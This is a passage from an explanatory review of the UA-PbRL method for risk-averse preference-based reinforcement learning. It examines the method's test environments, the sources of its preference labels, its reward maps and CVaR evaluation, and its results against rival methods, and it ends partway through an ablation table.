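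## Which environments test risk avoidance, and where do their preference labels come from?

In most of UA-PbRL's test environments, random noise makes part of the map risky to cross. The same noise makes the recorded trajectories so varied that each one appears in few comparisons. The environments do not vary the danger and the scarcity of comparisons separately. Most of their preference labels come from a formula or a weighted coin flip. UA-PbRL's language-model tests use human labels, but among its navigation and robot tasks, only those with two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Walker, do. The people who judged these robots could not have known about the danger.

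| Environment | Source of risk | Recorded behaviour | Comparisons | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Gridworlds | random actions | 500 trajectories per policy | 5,000, with 8-step segments | coin flip that favours the risky route |
| Three Risky PointMazes | noise in movement | 30 trajectories per policy | 2,000, with 100-step segments | the same coin flip |
| Risky Ant and Risky Swimmer | noise in movement | 100 trajectories per policy | 5,000 each, with 100-step segments | formula based on rewards and risky steps |
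| HalfCheetah and Walker | rare penalties for speed or tilt | existing public datasets | 2,000 per dataset, with 200-step segments | crowd workers |

### Gridworlds and mazes

Each Gridworld is a 7 × 7 grid with walls, a start and a goal. The agent moves up, down, left or right for at most 50 steps. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. In risky cells, the environment has a 0.1 probability of replacing the chosen action with a random one. In Gridworld 1, the short route crosses risky cells at the bottom right, while a slightly longer safe route follows the left and top edges.

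The danger is mild. If all four actions are equally likely, a random action differs from the chosen one three times in four, so an agent takes an unintended action 0.75 times on average during a ten-step crossing. Each one usually loses it a step or two and leaves dozens of steps to reach the goal, so under the true reward it has almost no reason to take the longer route.

The Risky PointMazes use the same three layouts, but the agent steers a ball through continuous space for up to 600 steps. In the risky regions, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05 disturbs each movement. Xu and colleagues do not state the reward. In the first maze, three methods averaged exactly −60 in their worst tenth of episodes, which fits a penalty of 0.1 for each of 600 steps. Positive scores elsewhere suggest a bonus for reaching the goal. A bad outcome therefore probably means failing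 to reach the goal within 600 steps.

For both kinds of environment, the researchers trained some policies to take the short risky route and others to avoid it. They recorded the same number of trajectories from each policy and picked pairs of segments at random. When a pair contained one risky and one cautious trajectory, they labelled the risky one as preferred with probability 0.6. They chose 0.6 to encourage risk-taking, and also tried 0.7 and 0.8 in the Gridworlds. About half of random pairs contain two trajectories of the same kind, and the paper gives no labelling rule for those.

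As described, the coin flip depends only on which kind of policy produced the segment. A crossing in which the agent went badly astray is as likely to win as a smooth one, so the labels contain no information about danger. However, they largely determine the average rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 0.41 in total reward, or about 0.05 per step over eight steps. This matches the gap between the learned rewards on the two routes in Gridworld 1. The majority of labels favor the risky route, so an agent that avoids it is going against the preferences it was trained on.

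### Ant and Swimmer

In Risky Ant, a four-legged robot walks from position (2, 2) to (8, 8). A risky disc of radius 2, centred at (5, 5), lies across the straight path. In Risky Swimmer, a robot with three segments and two rotors travels from (1, 1) to (5, 5), and the disc has radius 1 and is centred at (3, 3). The reward at each step is 0.1 times the robot's velocity minus its distance to the goal. Inside the disc, Gaussian noise (again 0.05) disturbs the robot's movement. An episode ends when the robot comes within 1 unit of the goal, or after 400 steps for Ant and 1,000 for Swimmer. The shortest path around the disc is only about 11% longer than the straight line for Ant and 6% longer for Swimmer.

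These tasks are based on Ma and colleagues' Risky PointMass and Risky Ant, where the danger is a rare penalty and the robot moves normally. In Risky PointMass, a point moves through a unit square with a disc of radius 0.3 in the middle. Each step inside the disc adds a reward of −50 with probability 0.1. The description of their Ant task gives two different penalties, −50 with probability 0.1 and −90 with probability 0.05. Xu and colleagues replaced the penalty with noise, which also scatters the trajectories.

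The training data also differ. Ma and colleagues used all the experience a risk-neutral agent collected during training, which in Risky PointMass included no fully safe behaviour. Xu and colleagues trained two agents online for 1,000 episodes, one to maximise mean return and the other CVaR, and recorded 100 trajectories from each. Half of their trajectories therefore come from an agent trained to be cautious, and an offline learner can imitate that agent.

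A formula then labels each pair of 100-step segments. If their total true rewards differ by more than 10, it marks the segment with the higher total as preferred. Otherwise, it marks the one with more steps in the risky region as preferred. A gap of 10 over 100 steps is only 0.1 per step, roughly the difference between being 5.0 and 5.1 from the goal. Segments from different stages of a journey usually differ by much more. If the segments' average distances from the goal were spread evenly over a range of 6, only about 3% of random pairs would be close enough for the second rule to apply, and most labels would favour the segment nearer the goal.

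### Penalties for speed and tilt

HalfCheetah and Walker come from D4RL, a collection of offline datasets (Fu et al., 2020). The original tasks are deterministic, so *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause, 2021) added random penalties to represent events such as the robot breaking. HalfCheetah receives −70 with probability 0.1 at each step where its speed exceeds a threshold. Walker receives −30 with the same probability when its body tilts by more than 0.5 radians, and it falls at 1 radian, which ends the episode.

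Xu and colleagues use two datasets for each robot. "Medium-replay" contains the experience of a partly trained agent, and "medium-expert" mixes expert runs with weaker ones. They set HalfCheetah's speed threshold at 4 for medium-replay and 6 for medium-expert.

An agent does not need to be risk-averse to avoid these penalties. HalfCheetah's original reward per step is roughly its forward speed, and the average penalty for breaking the limit is 7 per step. With a limit of 4, speeding therefore raises average return only if the robot can run faster than about 11. In Risky PointMass, a step inside the disc reduces return by at least 5 on average, while a step outside reduces it by less than 1.4, so even a risk-neutral agent should go around the disc. These tasks test whether an agent learns about rare losses, but hardly test whether it will give up average return for safety.

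In a small driving task by Armengol Urpí and colleagues, driving faster can raise the mean return but also increases the risk of a low one. Each step subtracts 10 from the return, and each step above the speed limit subtracts another 25 with probability 0.2. An agent that accelerated as hard as possible had a mean return of 79.8 but a CVaR at 0.1 of only 15.6. An agent that stayed within the limit scored 48.0 on both measures.

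### What the human judges could see

The human labels come from *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), a public platform and collection of datasets for preference-based learning. The researchers paid about 100 crowd workers with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics. For each HalfCheetah and Walker dataset, the workers compared 2,000 pairs of four-second clips, with ties allowed. The researchers gave them five expert-labelled examples as a guide, checked their work against a small set of expert labels, and discarded work that fell below an accuracy threshold.

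The workers were told to prefer the robot that moved farther to the right, provided both moved steadily, and to mark down robots that were about to fall or moved abnormally. Their instructions did not mention a speed limit or random damage. Other researchers added the penalties to the reward as numbers, which would not have appeared in the clips, so the penalties cannot have influenced the human labels. They can still affect how researchers score the trained agent.

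In HalfCheetah, the labels favour the behaviour that the penalty punishes, because the faster of two steady robots is preferred. In Walker, a strong tilt can look like the start of a fall, which the workers were told to mark down, so an agent that stays upright may have learned to do so from the labels alone. HalfCheetah is therefore the better test of whether reward uncertainty makes an agent cautious.

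Xu and colleagues attribute their method's caution in these tasks to the "inherent sparsity of riskier behaviors" in the data, but they do not report how often their medium-replay and medium-expert datasets exceed the limits. Their explanation is more plausible for medium-replay, which includes the agent's early attempts, than for medium-expert. Armengol Urpí and colleagues found that most of the data in their own medium and expert datasets lay in the risky region, even with a speed limit of 10 for the HalfCheetah expert data. Xu and colleagues' medium-expert dataset also includes expert runs and has a limit of only 6, so speeding is probably common there.

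### How noise makes comparisons scarce

In Gridworld 1, the most common segment appears in 1,277 comparisons, while 90% of segments appear at most 11 times and some only once. The most common segments in the other two maps appear 1,011 and 617 times. The sampling treats all recorded trajectories equally, but the counts are uneven because some segments are exact copies of each other.

If the cautious policy always follows the same 12-step path, its 500 trajectories contain only five different 8-step segments. The 5,000 comparisons have 10,000 places for segments, and half go to this policy, so each of its segments appears about 1,000 times, close to the observed maximum. The risky policy produces many more different segments because of noise, so each fills fewer of the other 5,000 places on average.

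The risky route as a whole therefore appears just as often as the safe one. About 2,500 comparisons are between the two routes, enough to estimate the risky route's lead of 0.41 with a standard error of 0.04. The risky route's reward looks uncertain only if the model treats slightly different crossings as separate items. A network that generalises across these crossings should estimate the risky route's reward with almost as little uncertainty as the safe route's. Better generalisation would therefore weaken the signal that UA-PbRL uses to detect danger.

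Xu and colleagues give no counts for the continuous environments, but argue that the same principle applies because safe trajectories lie close together and risky ones are spread out. To support the link between danger and scarcity, they give the example of an operator taking a robot into unfamiliar terrain, where unpredictable obstacles make its behaviour more varied. That can happen, but dangerous situations are not always rare in the data, nor safe ones common. Many drivers' records include a busy road junction, despite its danger, and may never include a quiet, safe park path.

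### Environments that would separate danger from scarcity

A better test would include all four combinations of danger and coverage.

| | Often compared | Seldom compared |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | narrow corridor with rare failures | UA-PbRL's noisy regions |
| Safe | ordinary corridor | open field with many equally good paths |

In the dangerous corridor, the agent could move exactly as intended but have a small chance of failure at each step. Successful crossings would then be identical, so their segments would appear in many comparisons. The judges would have to see the failures and mark them down, or no method could learn about the danger from the labels. In the open field, a policy could choose at random among the 252 shortest paths between opposite corners of a 6 × 6-cell square. An agent that responds only to the scarcity of comparisons would enter the dangerous corridor and avoid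 the harmless field.

A simpler experiment would keep UA-PbRL's Gridworlds and change only the sampling, so that every distinct segment appears in about the same number of comparisons. If the agent still avoided the noisy cells, a shortage of comparisons could not be the reason.

Some existing tasks cover parts of this design. In the Reacher task that Javed and colleagues used, no comparison shows the arm in the uncertain region, which could be good or bad. Ma and colleagues' discs could provide a dangerous region with good coverage, because their penalties do not scatter the trajectories, but the agents in that work learn from given rewards. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) tests simulated marine vessels and indoor drones that cannot fully observe the risks. In that paper, "preference" means the weight the agent gives to each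 part of the return distribution, so these tests do not involve human comparisons either.

For human labels, the driving datasets from Yuan and colleagues are a promising starting point. They cover three traffic scenarios with 2,000 comparisons each. In one, other cars change lanes aggressively or brake suddenly. Collisions are visible in the clips, and the workers were told to prefer a car that avoided a collision over one that did not. Researchers could vary how many comparisons they keep from each type of situation and check whether the trained agent avoids the dangerous situations or just the rare ones.

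## How are learned rewards, routes and risk attitudes shown and measured?

A 7 × 7 Gridworld is small enough to show every learned reward in one picture. Xu and colleagues print the mean and standard deviation in each cell and shade the cells, using darker orange for larger standard deviations. For the continuous tasks, they use drawn routes, training curves and averages over test episodes.

### Reward maps

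The map of Gridworld 1 has three kinds of cell.

| Cells | Mean reward per step | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe route (12 cells) | −0.054 to −0.051 | 0.003 or less |
| Risky route and its surroundings (21 cells) | −0.010 to 0.007 | 0.046 to 0.088 |
| All others (16 cells) | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The sixteen cells in the last row presumably include walls, the goal and places that no recorded trajectory visited. A reader could mistake "0.000 ± 0.000" for certainty about a neutral reward, although the model has no evidence there. The shading makes this worse, because 0.000 and 0.002 look the same on a scale that runs to 0.08. Leaving these cells blank would avoid the problem. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) maps rewards learned from several kinds of simulated feedback, using a method that pulls each estimate towards a broad prior with a standard deviation of 1. When the method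 is trained on demonstrations alone, the variance is low along the demonstrated routes, but large areas elsewhere remain uncertain.

Both routes in Gridworld 1 appear to start in the bottom-left cell, which has a standard deviation of 0.074. Every trajectory passes through this cell, so a lack of visits cannot explain its wide spread. The reward network's output also depends on the action and on earlier steps, and the paper does not explain how the map reduces these outputs to one pair of numbers per cell.

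The standard deviations are also smaller than the comparison counts justify. If noise is independent across steps, a standard deviation of 0.08 per step gives 0.08 × √8 ≈ 0.23 for an eight-step segment. For a segment compared against an average opponent, the exact posterior under a neutral prior has a standard deviation of 1.0 after two wins and one loss, and still 0.6 after seven wins and four losses. Most segments in Gridworld 1 appear in no more than eleven comparisons, so the map can at best show where uncertainty is higher, not how large it is.

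The other two maps show a similar but less consistent contrast. In Gridworld 2, one cell with a standard deviation of 0.073 has the lowest mean on the map, −0.087, so uncertain cells do not always have higher means. In Gridworld 3, some cells with means typical of the safe route have standard deviations of up to 0.042. The three maps' colour scales end at 0.08, 0.12 and 0.10 respectively, so the same shade represents a different amount of uncertainty on each map.

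The choice of zero point can also mislead. Adding 0.05 to every step's reward would turn the apparent penalty on the safe route into an apparent bonus for the risky one, without changing any predicted choice between segments of equal length. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, therefore simplify a learned reward function into an equivalent one before plotting it, and find that this often makes it much easier to understand. But functions that predict the same choices can still lead to different behaviour. For example, the extra 0.05 per step would reward the agent for staying in the grid as long as possible.

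Even without that change, no cell in Gridworld 1 stands out as the goal, because the coin-flip labels contained no information about reaching it. An agent that maximised the mean rewards on the map would lose almost nothing by waiting among the risky cells, but about 0.6 by taking the safe route. The critic's penalty on actions missing from the data presumably helps lead the trained agent to the goal, but a reward map cannot show that effect.

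Researchers can also measure how close a learned reward function is to the true one. Baur and colleagues use EPIC distance, which is zero if two reward functions differ only by a positive scale factor, a constant, or bonuses that do not affect which policy is best. In one of their grids, the rewards learned from two combinations of feedback types were almost equally far from the true reward, at 0.380 and 0.383. The agents trained on them scored 82.3 and 100, on a scale where 100 matches an agent trained on the true reward. A small overall error can still matter a lot if it occurs in states where the agent has to choose.

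Even the correct mean and standard deviation of the reward in every cell may not be enough for a risk-averse agent. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives an example with two states that a policy visits equally often and whose rewards have the same mean and variance. Only one of them can lead to a total return below the CVaR cut-off, so only that state's rewards affect the tail.

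### Changing the strength of the preference

To find out where the spread comes from, Xu and colleagues raised the probability that a risky segment is preferred to a cautious one from 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.8. They report that the gap in mean reward between the regions grew, while the gap in variance stayed "relatively stable".

The Bradley-Terry model predicts the change in the means, with the risky route's lead per step rising from about 0.05 to 0.11 and then 0.17. The variance would have fallen noticeably if it mainly reflected disagreement in the labels, but the test is not very sensitive because the variance of a single label, $p(1-p)$, falls only from 0.24 to 0.16.

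Xu and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty "primarily stems from the offline dataset". The result supports this only in that it shows the strength of the preference is not the main cause. It does not show that scarce comparisons are the cause, because the trajectories and the number of comparisons stayed the same. The noise in the risky region and how often the network was trained on each step also stayed the same, and either could produce the same pattern.

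A more direct test would vary only the number of comparisons, for example from 500 to 5,000 and 50,000. For segments that already appear in many comparisons, a correct standard deviation would shrink by a factor of about 3.2 with each tenfold increase.

### Drawn routes

For each PointMaze, Xu and colleagues overlay ten test routes from an agent trained with ordinary PbRL and ten from a UA-PbRL agent. Unlike a table of rewards, the overlay makes the difference in strategy obvious. In the first maze, the PbRL agent tends to go straight through the risky region, while the UA-PbRL agent takes the longer way round.

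Ten routes give little information about rare failures, however. If an agent fails in 10% of episodes, there is a 35% chance that ten independent routes will include no failures. Even if all ten succeed, the failure rate could be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. With a hundred successes out of a hundred, that limit falls to 3%. Ma and colleagues plotted all 100 test routes for each agent in Risky PointMass.

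A line on a map also does not show how long an agent spends in each place. An agent that crosses a risky region in 20 steps can leave nearly the same line as one that gets stuck there for 200. The drawn routes do not show how much training runs differ, either. In the first PointMaze, UA-PbRL agents spent an average of 86 steps per episode in the risky region, with a standard deviation of 86, so ten routes round the outside cannot represent all of the agents' behaviour.

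### Mean and tail over 100 episodes

For the main tables, Xu and colleagues run each trained agent for 100 test episodes. They record each episode's total true reward, which the agent did not see in training, and its number of *violations*, meaning time steps in the risky region or beyond a risk limit. For each measure, they report the mean and the CVaR at 0.1, which is the average over the ten episodes with the lowest reward or the most violations.

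These need not be the same episodes. Suppose an agent in a maze produces the following results:

| Episodes | Reward | Violations | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 0 | takes the safe route to the goal |
| 10 | 30 | 200 | crosses the risky region slowly |
| 10 | −60 | 0 | gets lost on safe ground |

The CVaR is −60 for rewards and 200 for violations. In the ten episodes with the lowest reward, the agent never entered the risky region. Reporting the average violations in those ten episodes, or plotting each episode's reward against its violations, could help readers avoid assuming that entering the region led to the low rewards.

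Violation counts are not always comparable between papers either, because Ma and colleagues report totals over all test episodes and Xu and colleagues report averages per episode. For example, one of Ma and colleagues' risk-neutral agents in Risky PointMass had 108 violations and a mean return of −8.6. That count can't be a per-episode average, because each violation lowers the return by 5 on average, so 108 in one episode would lower it by about 540.

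Ma and colleagues also report the median return, which describes a typical episode. In Risky PointMass, their risk-averse agent had a slightly worse median than this risk-neutral agent (−4.9 against −4.1) but a much better CVaR (−14.7 against −52.0). Its mean was also better (−6.1 against −8.6), so the mean alone would not show that it did worse in a typical episode.

Tail averages are noisy because, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, only the tail's share of the sampled episodes contributes to the estimate, here ten out of 100. They can also be too optimistic. The delivery robot on the short route across the yard gets stuck 10% of the time and has a true CVaR of −50. If it gets stuck only seven times in 100 trips, the worst ten average −32, and if it gets stuck more than ten times, they still average −50. The estimate can therefore be too high but never too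 low, and its expected value is about −43.

Troop, Godin and Yu (2019), in *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR*, estimate the CVaR by fitting a curve to the tail and extrapolating beyond the observed outcomes. This estimate was more accurate than the sample average for some distributions. Running more test episodes is simpler when the environment is a simulation.

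### Training curves and random seeds

Xu and colleagues plot the mean and CVaR of rewards and violations throughout training in the PointMazes, while their tables cover only the final agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises distinguishing the two, because a training curve shows how learning progresses and a final test measures performance under fixed conditions. A curve can reveal that a good final score came from a lucky stopping point. These curves can't be drawn from offline data alone, since each point requires test episodes in the environment.

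Results averaged over only four random seeds can also vary a lot by chance. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, compares training curves averaged over 3 and 20 seeds. With three, the confidence bands overlapped for most of training, so it was unclear which method was better. Averaged over tasks, the 95% interval around the final score was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five.

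The "±" values in UA-PbRL's tables are standard deviations, not confidence intervals. If they measure the spread between the four seeds, a 95% interval for the mean is about 1.6 times as wide. For example, the UA-PbRL agent's 21.8 ± 3.9 violations in Risky Ant would become 21.8 ± 6.2.

### Varying the risk level

Xu and colleagues show the effect of risk attitude by training separate agents for Risky Ant at four CVaR levels. They evaluate every agent by its mean and its CVaR at 0.1, whatever level it was trained for.

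| Training level α | Mean reward | CVaR of reward | Mean violations | CVaR of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2,084 | −2,420 | 19.1 | 83.2 |
| 0.1 | −1,896 | −2,215 | 21.8 | 124.5 |
| 0.2 | −1,993 | −2,539 | 30.1 | 149.0 |
| 1 | −1,768 | −2,635 | 53.2 | 209.5 |

Violations fall steadily as the agent becomes more risk-averse, but rewards do not follow a steady pattern. This does not by itself mean that training failed, because an agent trained at a given risk level only has to do best when judged at that level. The table allows this check at two of the four levels, and both results are as expected. The agent trained at α = 1 has the highest mean reward, and the agent trained at α = 0.1 has the highest CVaR at 0.1. A complete check would judge every agent at all four levels. Even then, the agent trained at a given level might not do best there, because the agents were trained on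 learned rewards and the table uses true rewards.

The difference in mean violations between α = 0.05 and α = 0.1 could easily be due to chance, but the difference between α = 0.2 and α = 1 is much larger than the spread suggests. The worst ten of a hundred episodes contain 57% of the violations at α = 0.1 (1,245 of 2,180) and 39% at α = 1. The risk-averse agent enters the region much less overall, but a larger share of its violations comes from a few bad episodes.

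### Weights on quantiles

A risk attitude can also be drawn as a profile of weights on the quantiles of the return. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* uses such profiles in a method called Preference-Augmented Implicit Quantile Networks (PAIQN). If $\theta_k(s,a)$ is the $k$-th of $K$ quantiles, the value of an action is

$$Q_w(s,a)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\theta_k(s,a), \qquad w_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_k=1.$$

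Equal weights give the mean, which appears as a flat line. CVaR at 0.25 gives equal weight to the lowest quarter of the quantiles and none to the rest, so its profile is a step. During training, PAIQN tries out randomly drawn profiles that gradually flatten. At deployment, it can use the worst weights within a fixed distance of equal weights, which take the form

$$w_k \propto e^{-\lambda\,\theta_k(s,a)}.$$

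This profile falls smoothly from the worst outcomes to the best. Because it depends on the predicted returns, it differs between states and even between actions, so no single curve can represent the agent's risk attitude.

The worst-case setting is also less risk-averse than its name suggests. The tests with simulated marine vessels allowed a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.005 from equal weights. For a normal distribution, this puts an action's value √(2 × 0.005) = 0.1 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 1.27 for CVaR at 0.25.

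A more cautious profile did not always produce safer behaviour. The following results come from the same PAIQN training method with different weights at deployment.

| Weights at deployment | Collisions, easy setting | Collisions, hard setting | Time per successful trip, easy setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 0.25 | 88.0% | 90.7% | 145.7 s |
| CVaR at 0.5 | 5.3% | 17.3% | 35.0 s |
| CVaR at 0.75 | 4.0% | 18.0% | 34.2 s |
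| Mean | 4.0% | 18.0% | 34.0 s |
| Worst-case weights | 2.7% | 13.3% | 34.9 s |

Collisions here include leaving the permitted area. The researchers attribute the poor result at 0.25 to discarding the upper three quarters of the distribution. The long trips suggest that the vessel also hesitated, which would expose it to the currents for longer. At 0.25, it used the least energy of any setting in the easy environment, but that figure covers only the 8.7% of trips that succeeded.

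The paper also plots vessel routes for several risk settings. In one plot, the comparison method, Implicit Quantile Networks (IQN) without the varied training profiles, repeatedly collides or leaves the area. This plot shows failures on one difficult layout and makes IQN look much less reliable than it was. Over 150 layouts in the hard setting, IQN reached the goal 73.3% of the time when it maximised the mean.

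### Plots that would show more

A plot of all 100 returns, for example as a histogram for each agent, would show failures that the mean and a single tail average can conceal. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) gives an example from the game environment Craftax, where trained agents used extra computation to explore several continuations and follow a promising one. The share of episodes below the original mean fell from 34.5% to 27.5%, but the share of catastrophic episodes rose from 3.0% to 6.1%. (The two groups of runs were not perfectly matched, so this is not a clean measure of the method's effect.)

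The most useful plot missing from UA-PbRL would show each segment's learned standard deviation against its number of comparisons, with safe and risky segments in different colours. If the standard deviation reflects a scarcity of comparisons, both colours should lie on the same falling curve. If risky segments have a higher standard deviation than safe ones with the same number of comparisons, the standard deviation reflects something else. The Gridworld counts already exist, so the plot would need no new data.

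Another useful check would be to compare the critic's predicted tail with the returns the agent gets when it acts. Ma and colleagues did this for CODAC by running 100 trips from each of ten starting states. On a dataset of mixed quality for a walking robot, the critic predicted a CVaR of 59.9 and the trips gave 85.6, so the prediction was cautious but fairly close. On a dataset that included expert behaviour, the critic predicted −127.8 and the trips gave 265.3. Xu and colleagues report no such comparison for UA-PbRL. It would require scoring the trips with both the learned and the true rewards, to separate errors in the critic from errors in the reward model.

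## Do the trained agents avoid the risky regions, and at what cost?

Xu and colleagues tested UA-PbRL on nine control tasks: three mazes, two navigation tasks with simulated robots, and four datasets with human labels. Its agents averaged fewer violations than those trained with any competing method in eight of the nine tasks, and had the best reward in their worst tenth of episodes in all nine. In the mazes, this caution had no measurable drawback. In one HalfCheetah task, it seems to have made the robot about 30% slower. It is less clear that wide reward distributions made the agents cautious, because the experiments don't include the comparison that would show this.

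### The rival methods

Ordinary PbRL trains its policy with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), an offline algorithm that learns only the average return and uses a penalty like CODAC's. The other methods change one or more of these parts.

| Method | Reward model | What the policy maximises |
|---|---|---|
| PbRL | one number per step | average return |
| EN-PbRL ("ensemble neutral") | five models | average return |
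| ERS-PbRL ("ensemble risk-sensitive") | five models | CVaR |
| D-PbRL ("distributional") | one number per step | not stated; uses CODAC instead of CQL |
| Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) | none | agreement with people's choices |
| UA-PbRL | a distribution per step | CVaR |

CPL trains the policy directly by making the actions in preferred segments more likely than those in rejected ones. EN-PbRL is based on an online learning method. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the original method gives the agent a bonus for visiting places where the reward models disagree, so that it learns more from each comparison. An offline agent cannot explore, so EN-PbRL is a weaker baseline here than the original method would be online.

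UA-PbRL differs from ordinary PbRL in its reward model, critic and objective, so a gap between their results can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

### The mazes

The table gives the mean and standard deviation over four seeds, with CVaR at level 0.1. The noisy region lies on the shorter route in each maze.

| Maze | Method | Mean reward | CVaR of reward | Mean violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
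| 1 | PbRL | 30.8 ± 27.4 | −60.0 ± 0.0 | 272.7 ± 20.2 |
| 1 | ERS-PbRL | 25.0 ± 4.1 | −60.0 ± 0.0 | 172.3 ± 19.7 |
| 1 | UA-PbRL | 32.6 ± 33.5 | −16.6 ± 58.9 | 86.1 ± 86.4 |
| 2 | PbRL | 63.2 ± 5.0 | 42.3 ± 16.7 | 121.2 ± 5.9 |
| 2 | ERS-PbRL | 65.8 ± 5.2 | 48.3 ± 8.0 | 98.0 ± 16.1 |
| 2 | UA-PbRL | 65.4 ± 11.2 | 53.1 ± 10.5 | 5.2 ± 7.3 |
| 3 | PbRL | 64.2 ± 11.9 | 22.7 ± 51.7 | 71.1 ± 71.7 |
| 3 | ERS-PbRL | 67.7 ± 11.0 | 19.2 ± 68.5 | 53.7 ± 47.0 |
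| 3 | UA-PbRL | 70.3 ± 15.4 | 48.9 ± 55.1 | 27.7 ± 33.1 |

The clearest result is in PointMaze 2, where violations fall from 121.2 to 5.2 steps per episode and the mean reward stays about the same. The worst tenth of episodes accounts for 98% of the remaining violations, so the agents almost never enter the risky region in the other 90%.

In PointMaze 1, UA-PbRL also has far fewer violations than ordinary PbRL, but four seeds are too few to tell whether it differs from ERS-PbRL. Its worst-case reward of −16.6 is even less certain. The 95% interval runs from about −110 to 77, extending well below the −60 that an agent probably scores if it never reaches the goal. Given the standard deviation of 58.9, at least one of the four agents must have averaged −46 or lower in its worst episodes, and at least one above 12. So the method worked well in some training runs and nearly failed in others.

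CPL had the highest mean reward in PointMaze 1 (47.6) and the most violations (310.5, more than half of a full episode). This is expected of a method that imitates the preferred segments, since 60% of the labels comparing the two routes favour the risky one. In PointMaze 3, the spreads are so large that chance could explain all the differences between UA-PbRL and ordinary PbRL.

### Ant and Swimmer

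The navigation tasks show larger and more consistent differences.

| Method | Ant: mean reward | Ant: CVaR of reward | Ant: mean violations | Swimmer: mean reward | Swimmer: CVaR of reward | Swimmer: mean violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PbRL | −1,815 ± 96 | −3,092 ± 64 | 58.4 ± 4.9 | −2,822 ± 265 | −4,513 ± 432 | 332.9 ± 22.6 |
| CPL | −1,819 ± 85 | −2,804 ± 112 | 46.1 ± 7.8 | −2,498 ± 307 | −3,981 ± 302 | 293.8 ± 39.6 |
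| D-PbRL | −1,583 ± 75 | −2,922 ± 99 | 68.5 ± 6.5 | −2,698 ± 192 | −4,316 ± 310 | 316.7 ± 31.9 |
| ERS-PbRL | −1,677 ± 70 | −2,592 ± 102 | 51.2 ± 5.6 | −2,791 ± 200 | −3,792 ± 265 | 220.1 ± 28.6 |
| UA-PbRL | −1,896 ± 70 | −2,215 ± 99 | 21.8 ± 3.9 | −2,913 ± 184 | −3,498 ± 231 | 113.6 ± 11.5 |

In both tasks, UA-PbRL has about a third as many violations as ordinary PbRL. Its mean reward is 3% to 4% worse, a difference that could be due to chance. However, ordinary PbRL is a weak baseline for measuring how much reward is lost through caution. In Ant, UA-PbRL's mean reward is about 20% worse than that of D-PbRL, which has the best mean reward in that task.

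The violation counts are better evidence that UA-PbRL avoids the risky region than its gain in worst-case reward, part of which probably comes from failing less often outside that region. The reward at each step is essentially minus the distance to the goal. No point in Ant's risky disc is more than 6.24 from the goal, so an episode spent entirely inside it would score no worse than about −2,500, while a robot that never left the start would score about −3,400. Ordinary PbRL averages −3,092 in its worst episodes, so those robots must have spent much of their time outside the disc and far from the goal. The noise may have thrown some of them back out, but others may have failed to walk. In Swimmer, the limit inside the disc is about −3,830, and ordinary PbRL averages −4,513 in its worst episodes.

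### Walker and HalfCheetah with human labels

Each cell of the next table gives the mean reward and then the mean violations.

| Dataset | PbRL | D-PbRL | ERS-PbRL | UA-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-replay | 449 / 46.3 | 395 / 22.9 | 518 / 10.7 | 679 / 0.0 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 426 / 55.5 | 511 / 45.4 | 919 / 12.4 | 1,153 / 13.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 31 / 83.4 | 66 / 81.3 | 260 / 44.1 | 384 / 17.1 |
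| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 553 / 105.5 | 537 / 74.5 | 536 / 62.0 | 551 / 49.0 |

On Walker medium-expert, ERS-PbRL and UA-PbRL have similarly few violations, but UA-PbRL earns more reward and has fewer violations in its worst episodes (32.5 against 67.2 for ERS-PbRL). The Walker agents may also have learned to stay upright from the labels alone.

On HalfCheetah medium-expert, all the methods have similar mean rewards, and the worst-case rewards of ordinary PbRL (133.9 ± 62.9) and UA-PbRL (183.9 ± 48.7) are too close to distinguish. But UA-PbRL has fewer violations. At an average penalty of 7 points per violation, this reduces its penalties by about 396 points per episode. Because its total reward is about the same, its original reward, which mostly measures forward speed, must be lower by about as much. Without the penalties, the reward is 1,292 for ordinary PbRL and 894 for UA-PbRL,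 a drop of 31%. On medium-replay, the original reward drops by 18%, and the reduction in penalties is more than four times as large as that loss.

HalfCheetah provides some of the best evidence that uncertain rewards can make an agent cautious. The robot's movement has no added noise, and the human labels could not reveal the penalties. If the agents trained only on learned rewards, as the published algorithm specifies, something other than the penalties slowed them down. Uncertainty about the reward for fast running may have done so, but a method that slows the robot in general would produce the same result.

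The small spreads in these tasks are also puzzling. A penalty of 70 with probability 0.1 adds a variance of 70² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 441 per violation. With 105.5 violations per episode, luck in the penalties alone would give the average over 100 episodes a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{441 \times 105.5}{100}} \approx 21.6.$$

Xu and colleagues report 22.5 for ordinary PbRL on HalfCheetah medium-expert. For UA-PbRL, the calculation gives 14.7 and the paper reports 17.1. The calculated and reported figures are about as close for the other three methods. This suggests that the training runs differed little, either because training was unusually repeatable or because the four seeds changed the test episodes but not the trained agent. By contrast, when Ma and colleagues trained CODAC five times on a similar Walker dataset, the mean reward was 450 with a spread of 193.

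### Which part of the method makes the difference?

For Ant and Swimmer, Xu and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of UA-PbRL. One replaces the learned prior with a uniform one, and the other maximises the average return instead of CVaR. The table gives the mean violations by reward model and objective, with Ant first and Swimmer second. It lists D-PbRL as maximising the average return, which is an assumption.

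| Reward model | Average return | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
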